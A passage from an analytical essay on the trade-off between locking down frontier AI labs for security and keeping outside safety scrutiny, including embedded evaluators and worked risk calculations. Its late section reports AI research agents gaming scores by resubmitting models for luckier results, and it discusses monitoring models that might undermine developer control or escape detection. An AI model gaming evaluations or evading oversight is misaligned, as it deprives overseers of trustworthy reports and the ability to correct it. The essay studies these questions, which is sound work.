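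OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. These procedures would be sensible in any scheme, and OpenAI invited outsiders voluntarily.

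The scheme still falls well short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasts the scheme with METR's October proposal that evaluators should ideally have the same access as an employee studying similar questions, including access to training code. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

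Three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

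The narrow scope also limits what a favourable report could establish. Apollo will assess, among other things, the claim that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use. It can examine only agreed models and periods, so an attempt at another time would not appear in its evidence. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. A single clear case of misconduct would be worth reporting even with restricted access, but the value of a clean result would depend heavily on how complete the records were.

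### Examiners who live in

Voluntary arrangements let the lab choose its evaluators and end their contracts. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators negotiating from a weak position, with no uniform rules to support them. A lab may replace an evaluator that insists on better terms with one that does not.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal of November 2026, would have the government choose the evaluators placed inside labs. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw up a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and hacking. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, and check that the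 safeguards matched the danger while the company was still building the model. The proposal's precedents are the federal examiners at large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon inspectors who work inside weapons factories.

On paper, this would prevent the developer from picking the examiners or shutting them out because it disliked their findings. The examiners would have to make sure that companies followed the standards, and would also check protection against theft, so one job would cover both lockdown and scrutiny. But the text does not specify whether an examiner could halt a training run, who would pay, or what the public would learn. It also limits the examiners to national security, so they might neglect subtler kinds of misalignment.

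Bank supervision offers answers to some of these questions. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work full time at the largest American banks, and their agencies can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice. Banks fund the Comptroller's office through compulsory fees, so a bank cannot punish a strict examiner by cancelling a contract. Labs could fund their examiners the same way.

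The record of bank examiners is mixed, though. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. More than 100 federal examiners worked at the bank, but regulators had stationed none of them in the unit responsible, so their full access did not help. Evaluators could easily miss a problem for the same reason in a lab running thousands of experiments.

Resident examiners can also come to see things as their hosts do, a problem that economists call regulatory capture. A review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found its supervisors too deferential to banks. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, later said her superiors had pressed her to soften a critical finding and then dismissed her for refusing. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. AI examiners would also be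 tempted to go easy on labs, which pay far more than the government does and would be the obvious place to work next. Cooling-off periods and regular rotation would help, but examiners who rotate would lose some of their knowledge of a company's systems.

American law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, partly because a public warning could start a run on the bank. A similar rule for AI would satisfy labs worried about secrets, but it would leave supervisors solely responsible for acting on what they find, since outside researchers could not check the supervisors' conclusions or look for the same fault elsewhere.

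### Evaluators as a route for theft

Admitting more people to a lab and adding terminals gives spies more people they could recruit and hackers more machines they could attack. How much this matters depends on how many people already have access. If each person with access had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking secrets to a spy, a lab where 1,000 people had access would have about a 63.2% yearly chance of at least one leak, and adding six evaluators would raise it to 63.5%. In a locked-down project where 50 people had access, the same six would raise the chance from 4.9% to 5.4%.

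The added risk looks small in either case, but evaluators differ from other additions because their value comes from comparing what one team knows with what another has missed. If a lab adopted RAND's strictest rules on compartments, an evaluator who followed them might fail to connect warnings from different teams. An evaluator who was exempt would be an unusually good target for a foreign intelligence service.

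Labs worry about rivals as well as spies. According to Reuters, the precautions under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Observers would make theft harder, but they would also let the lab learn what the evaluators are looking for and may discourage staff from speaking frankly. Barring evaluators from working at two labs at once would require more of them, and they are scarce. It would also stop an evaluator who found a fault in one company's training from immediately looking for it at a competitor.

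A lab could reduce the risk by giving its few evaluators wide access on its own guarded machines and giving many more outsiders narrow access through enclaves. The evaluators could check that the file in the enclave was the model in daily use, and the outsiders could run tests that the evaluators had not thought of. Nobody has tried this combination on an unreleased frontier model. The lab would still decide which tests to approve, unless a law or contract gave that decision to somebody else.

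## What the balance depends on

Lockdown makes a careless rival less likely to build the most powerful AI first, but losing outside scrutiny may make the leading project's own AI more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on six things, and most people who disagree about lockdown disagree about at least one of them.

| What matters | Favours lockdown if | Favours openness if |
| --- | --- | --- |
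| How much of the lead thieves would take | Most of it | Little of it |
| How careful the rival is | Much less careful than the leader | About as careful |
| How hard misalignment is to detect | Insiders would catch it, or nobody would | Insiders would miss faults that others could catch |
| How much outsiders add | They mostly repeat the lab's own tests | They bring new methods and questions |
| How much of this secure access keeps | Most of it | Little of it |
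| Whether anyone acts on a warning | Leaders stop only when no rival is close | Leaders stop only under outside pressure |

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, purely as an illustration. Suppose an American project is ahead, but without lockdown a foreign rival has a 30% chance of winning the race. If the American project wins, its AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival wins, the chance is 30%, because the rival takes fewer precautions. The total risk is:

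0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 30% = 7% + 9% = 16%

Suppose lockdown halves the rival's chance of winning to 15%, while the loss of scrutiny raises the American project's own risk to r. The total risk becomes 0.85r + 4.5%, which is below 16% only if r is below about 13.5%. So lockdown helps if losing outside scrutiny adds less than about 3.5 percentage points to the project's own risk. If secure access replaced everything the outsiders did, r would stay at 10% and the total would fall to 13%.

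Other assumptions about the rival give different break-even points. In each case below, the American project starts with a 10% risk and the rival with a 30% chance of winning. Each figure is the highest risk from the American project's own AI at which lockdown still helps.

| Risk if the rival wins | Lockdown cuts the rival's chance to 25% | To 15% | To 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
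| 20% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| 30% | 11.3% | 13.5% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 12.7% | 17.1% | 20.5% |

If the rival is as careful as the American project, safety doesn't depend on who wins. Even excellent security then brings no safety benefit, and any loss of scrutiny increases the total risk.

Nobody can measure these risks precisely enough to tell 10% from 13.5%. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The lab researchers who spoke to Harris and Harris disagreed widely about such risks. The calculation can show which disagreements matter but cannot settle them.

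### The rival's chances and care

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act out an AI race. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and players who had neglected security often discovered late in the game that their lead was worthless. Players may steal more readily than governments, since nobody retaliates against them after the game. But it is realistic that they discovered this late, since a lab may not notice a theft.

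*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a developer could lose much of its lead through thefts much less ambitious than stealing weights. It also raises the possibility that AI will help developers improve their security enough to stop cyberattacks reliably. In that case a lab could get much of the benefit of lockdown without shutting people out, though better software would not stop an employee from passing on a method in conversation.

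People can also overestimate a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. If a rival's real chance of winning is 5%, lockdown can reduce it by at most five percentage points, however much outside scrutiny it prevents.

How careless a rival is depends partly on who it is. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* warns that when developers publish their designs, the most careless person in the world can set the pace of research. Theft has a similar effect if many groups can do it, because the least careful thief matters most. The case is less clear if China is the only rival, since Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is racing for superintelligence at all.

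Some people would also count a rival's victory as a disaster even if its AI worked perfectly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". For someone who takes that literally, the risk of disaster if the rival wins is 100%, and the break-even point in the example rises from 13.5% to about 26%. Better evidence about Chinese safety practices would not change this person's mind, because the disagreement is about values.

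### Noticing a fault and acting on it

The American project's 10% risk depends on whether people notice a fault and whether they then fix it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that its AI is dangerously misaligned to begin with. Insiders would notice half of such faults in time, and outsiders would notice half of the rest, so together they would notice 75%. When somebody does notice, there is an 80% chance that the leaders act and fix the fault. The remaining risk is:

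25% × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 10%

Without the outsiders, people would notice only 50% of faults and the risk would rise to 15%. That is above the break-even point of 13.5%, so lockdown would make matters worse. To bring the risk back down to 13.5%, secure access would have to preserve about 30% of what the outsiders had contributed, and prearranged tests alone might preserve much less.

Outsiders matter most when faults are hard, but not impossible, to find. If insiders noticed 95% of faults, losing the outsiders would add only half a point to the risk. If nobody could notice a fault, outsiders would add nothing. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it took control. If detection were hopeless, there would be less reason for outside scrutiny, but also less reason to build the system.

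Lockdown can also change the chance that leaders act on a warning. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead could make them more willing to take precautions. If lockdown raised the chance of action from 80% to 100%, the project's risk would be 12.5% even without outside scrutiny, and lockdown would help after all.

But secrecy also removes outside pressure, which can make leaders less likely to act. If their chance of acting fell from 80% to 60%, the risk would reach 13.75% even if secure access let outsiders contribute as much to detection as before. That is just enough to make lockdown harmful. The government's slow response to internal warnings about the SRAM-A missile suggests that losing outside pressure is a serious danger.

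*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why even a loud warning might not slow a race. If a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, each side faces the same possible loss whether it waits or goes first, so the size of that loss doesn't affect the decision. This assumes that waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely. That might be false if one particular model is found to be dangerous, because its developer could avoid the danger by not using it.

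The events of 2026 fit this distinction fairly well. Axios reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Bessent nevertheless ruled out a pause, saying China would not pause. But the Hugging Face attack, a specific failure of specific agents, led OpenAI to pause part of its work. Outsiders may therefore achieve more by finding concrete faults than by repeating general warnings, and they need access to find such faults.

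### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that only the winner of the race can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also studied races in which the loser's precautions matter, and found that these become more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's. A terrorist with a stolen model could do great harm without winning the race. If misuse of stolen models added two points to the total without lockdown but none with it, the break-even point would rise from 13.5% to 15.9%. This favours guarding the weights but does not justify hiding test results.

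The risk of concentrated power, by contrast, weakens the case for lockdown. If lockdown added three percentage points to the chance that a small group would use AI to seize control of the country, and this also counted as a catastrophe, the break-even point would fall to 10%. Any loss of scrutiny would then make lockdown do more harm than good.

The sum also leaves out the chance of an agreement between countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models when a country would break such an agreement. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth some larger amount, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A country that breaks the agreement has a better chance of winning if others are slow to detect the breach.

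Suppose winning is worth 2, losing or catastrophe is worth 0, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A country that broke the agreement would have about a 50% chance of winning if others noticed quickly. Breaking it would then be worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, so the country would do better to keep it. If slow detection raised that chance to 80%, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.44. Lockdown could therefore make an agreement harder to keep if it hid each country's progress, unless inspectors could still see enough to detect violations.

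Security might even speed up the race. The forum post *Peter Jordan's quick takes* argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a lasting advantage from training one, so fewer people would pay for it. The labs have raised enormous sums despite weak security, so this effect is probably small unless thefts become much more common.

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* suggests that publishing safety methods could make the rival more careful. In the example, if this cut the risk from a rival's victory from 30% to 20%, the total risk would fall to 13% without any lockdown, the same level that lockdown achieves when secure access works perfectly. Combining the two would reduce it to 11.5%, provided that the rival used the methods and that publishing them did not help it catch up.

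### Bostrom's case for choosing item by item

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for judging each kind of disclosure separately. He asked how openness affects both the chance that AI does what its designers intend and whether people then use it for the common good.

| What a lab could disclose | Bostrom's assessment | Main reason |
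| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code and science | Good in the short term, dangerous near the end of a race | Competitors catch up, so the leader can no longer afford to pause |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if they reveal little else | Outsiders can contribute work and independent views |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good | Rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush |

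Bostrom's main worry about open code and science is that they could lead to a close race, in which the leader can't stop for safety work without losing its lead, a point Aschenbrenner also makes. Some of that work may be possible only once a system is nearly complete, Bostrom adds, and a safety measure might make an AI a hundred times slower, which only a project far ahead could accept. The same argument applies to weights and methods that are stolen rather than published.

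Bostrom also explains why outsiders might help safety more than capability, although secrecy stops them from improving either. Developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because the feedback on capability is clearer, and outsiders can correct this bias. Outsiders may also put more of their effort into safety, which benefits everyone, than insiders who profit from a more capable product.

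He mentions an exception, which is that an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group might do worse by letting in less conscientious people. But he adds that most groups will believe they are unusually altruistic, so this exception is a convenient excuse for secrecy.

Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative, and he wrote when leading labs still published much of their work. His approach remains useful because lockdown measures vary widely in how much scrutiny they remove. It is less useful where a safety case overlaps with secret training methods.

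### What to secure first

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that labs need to secure algorithmic secrets years before they need equally strong security for weights. Stealing an old model such as GPT-4 would gain a thief little, but methods discovered now may go into much more powerful systems later. He still wants work on weight security to start at once, because it requires new hardware and redesigned data centres, which take years to get right. A lab that waited until it had a model worth protecting would have to either risk the model's theft or lose time building defences.

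Bostrom sees less danger in early openness about science than Aschenbrenner does. If dangerous AI is still far off, anything a lab publishes now will probably have spread by the time it matters, so a lab could start open and become secretive later. Their disagreement is largely about how much time is left. Today's methods would give nobody an edge in a final stage 20 years away, but they might in one only two years away.

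Another drawback of starting open and closing later is that a lab that can close whenever it likes cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of its AI. Bostrom notes that this promise is one of the main reasons for openness. He also points out that it may be easier to open later than to close, which favours starting closed.

Leaders have more reason to leave bad results out of their reports on capabilities and safety as their models become more powerful and the race gets closer. This is a reason to adopt reporting rules early, such as those Kokotajlo proposed for the AI Futures Project, and to put them into law, which is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues supports more secrecy about capabilities late in a race, but secrecy helps only if rivals would not learn the same facts by spying.

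It would be reasonable to start building protection for weights now, restrict new methods as they become more valuable, and maintain safety reporting throughout. The restrictions on methods are the most doubtful part, because they would prevent a lot of outside scrutiny and nobody knows in advance which methods will matter.

### When AI does the research

A locked-down lab might replace some of the outsiders with AI. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested part of this idea at Anthropic. They asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known kinds of failure in small, openly available models. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

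Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them and shared the results. They trained the model with each method for about 30 minutes on one chip. For every failure, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

The agents also beat human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found something better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the humans could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best result came from roughly 150 scored attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

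In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, though the audit measures only those ten failures.

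The study is mostly about fixing faults rather than noticing them. Humans had already named each failure and chosen the tests, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new. Emergent misalignment would have been such a failure before outsiders discovered it. In the example above, cheap AI researchers would therefore raise the 80% chance that a project fixes a known fault more than they would raise the 75% chance that somebody notices the fault.

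The agents also tended to propose similar methods. Of their methods for addressing the tendency to flatter users, 98% relied on the same basic technique. A thousand copies of one model may therefore add less than a few outsiders with different ideas, unless the lab pushes the copies to differ. Two more agents had to propose unusual methods. In a separate audit, one of the methods they found did much better on one failure, and another did worse on a different failure.

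Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final judgment about each suspected case, and the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Harder research could go wrong even without cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment work requires judgments that people find difficult to check. AIs doing this work could then produce a convincing safety argument with a serious mistake that human and AI reviewers all miss, and the lab would wrongly believe it had succeeded. Independent reviewers therefore become more valuable as AI does more of the work, especially if they use different models.

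Yet automation also strengthens the case for security, and not only because automated researchers could be stolen, as Aschenbrenner fears. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so testing a fix could take far longer than 30 minutes. Progress in safety might then fall behind progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get, and a lead would be more valuable. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern", so labs may face this problem soon.

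### Two reasonable positions

Two people can disagree about lockdown even if they agree on how much outside scrutiny reduces risk, for example that losing it would raise the American project's risk from 10% to 15%.

The first thinks theft would give a reckless rival a 40% chance of winning, that lockdown would cut this to 10%, and that the rival's AI would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. On these assumptions, lockdown lowers the total risk from 26% to 18.5%. She would oppose it only if she thought it would raise the project's own risk above about 23%.

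The second thinks the rival has a 30% chance of winning, would soon discover most of the methods itself, and would build an AI only moderately more dangerous than the American one, with a 20% risk. If lockdown cuts the rival's chance only to 25%, lockdown raises the total risk from 13% to about 16%.

The second person might still want to guard the weights. If that alone cut the rival's chance to 25% without excluding any outside examiners, the total would fall slightly, from 13% to 12.5%. The two would then disagree mainly about restricting outside access to publications, people and safety evidence.
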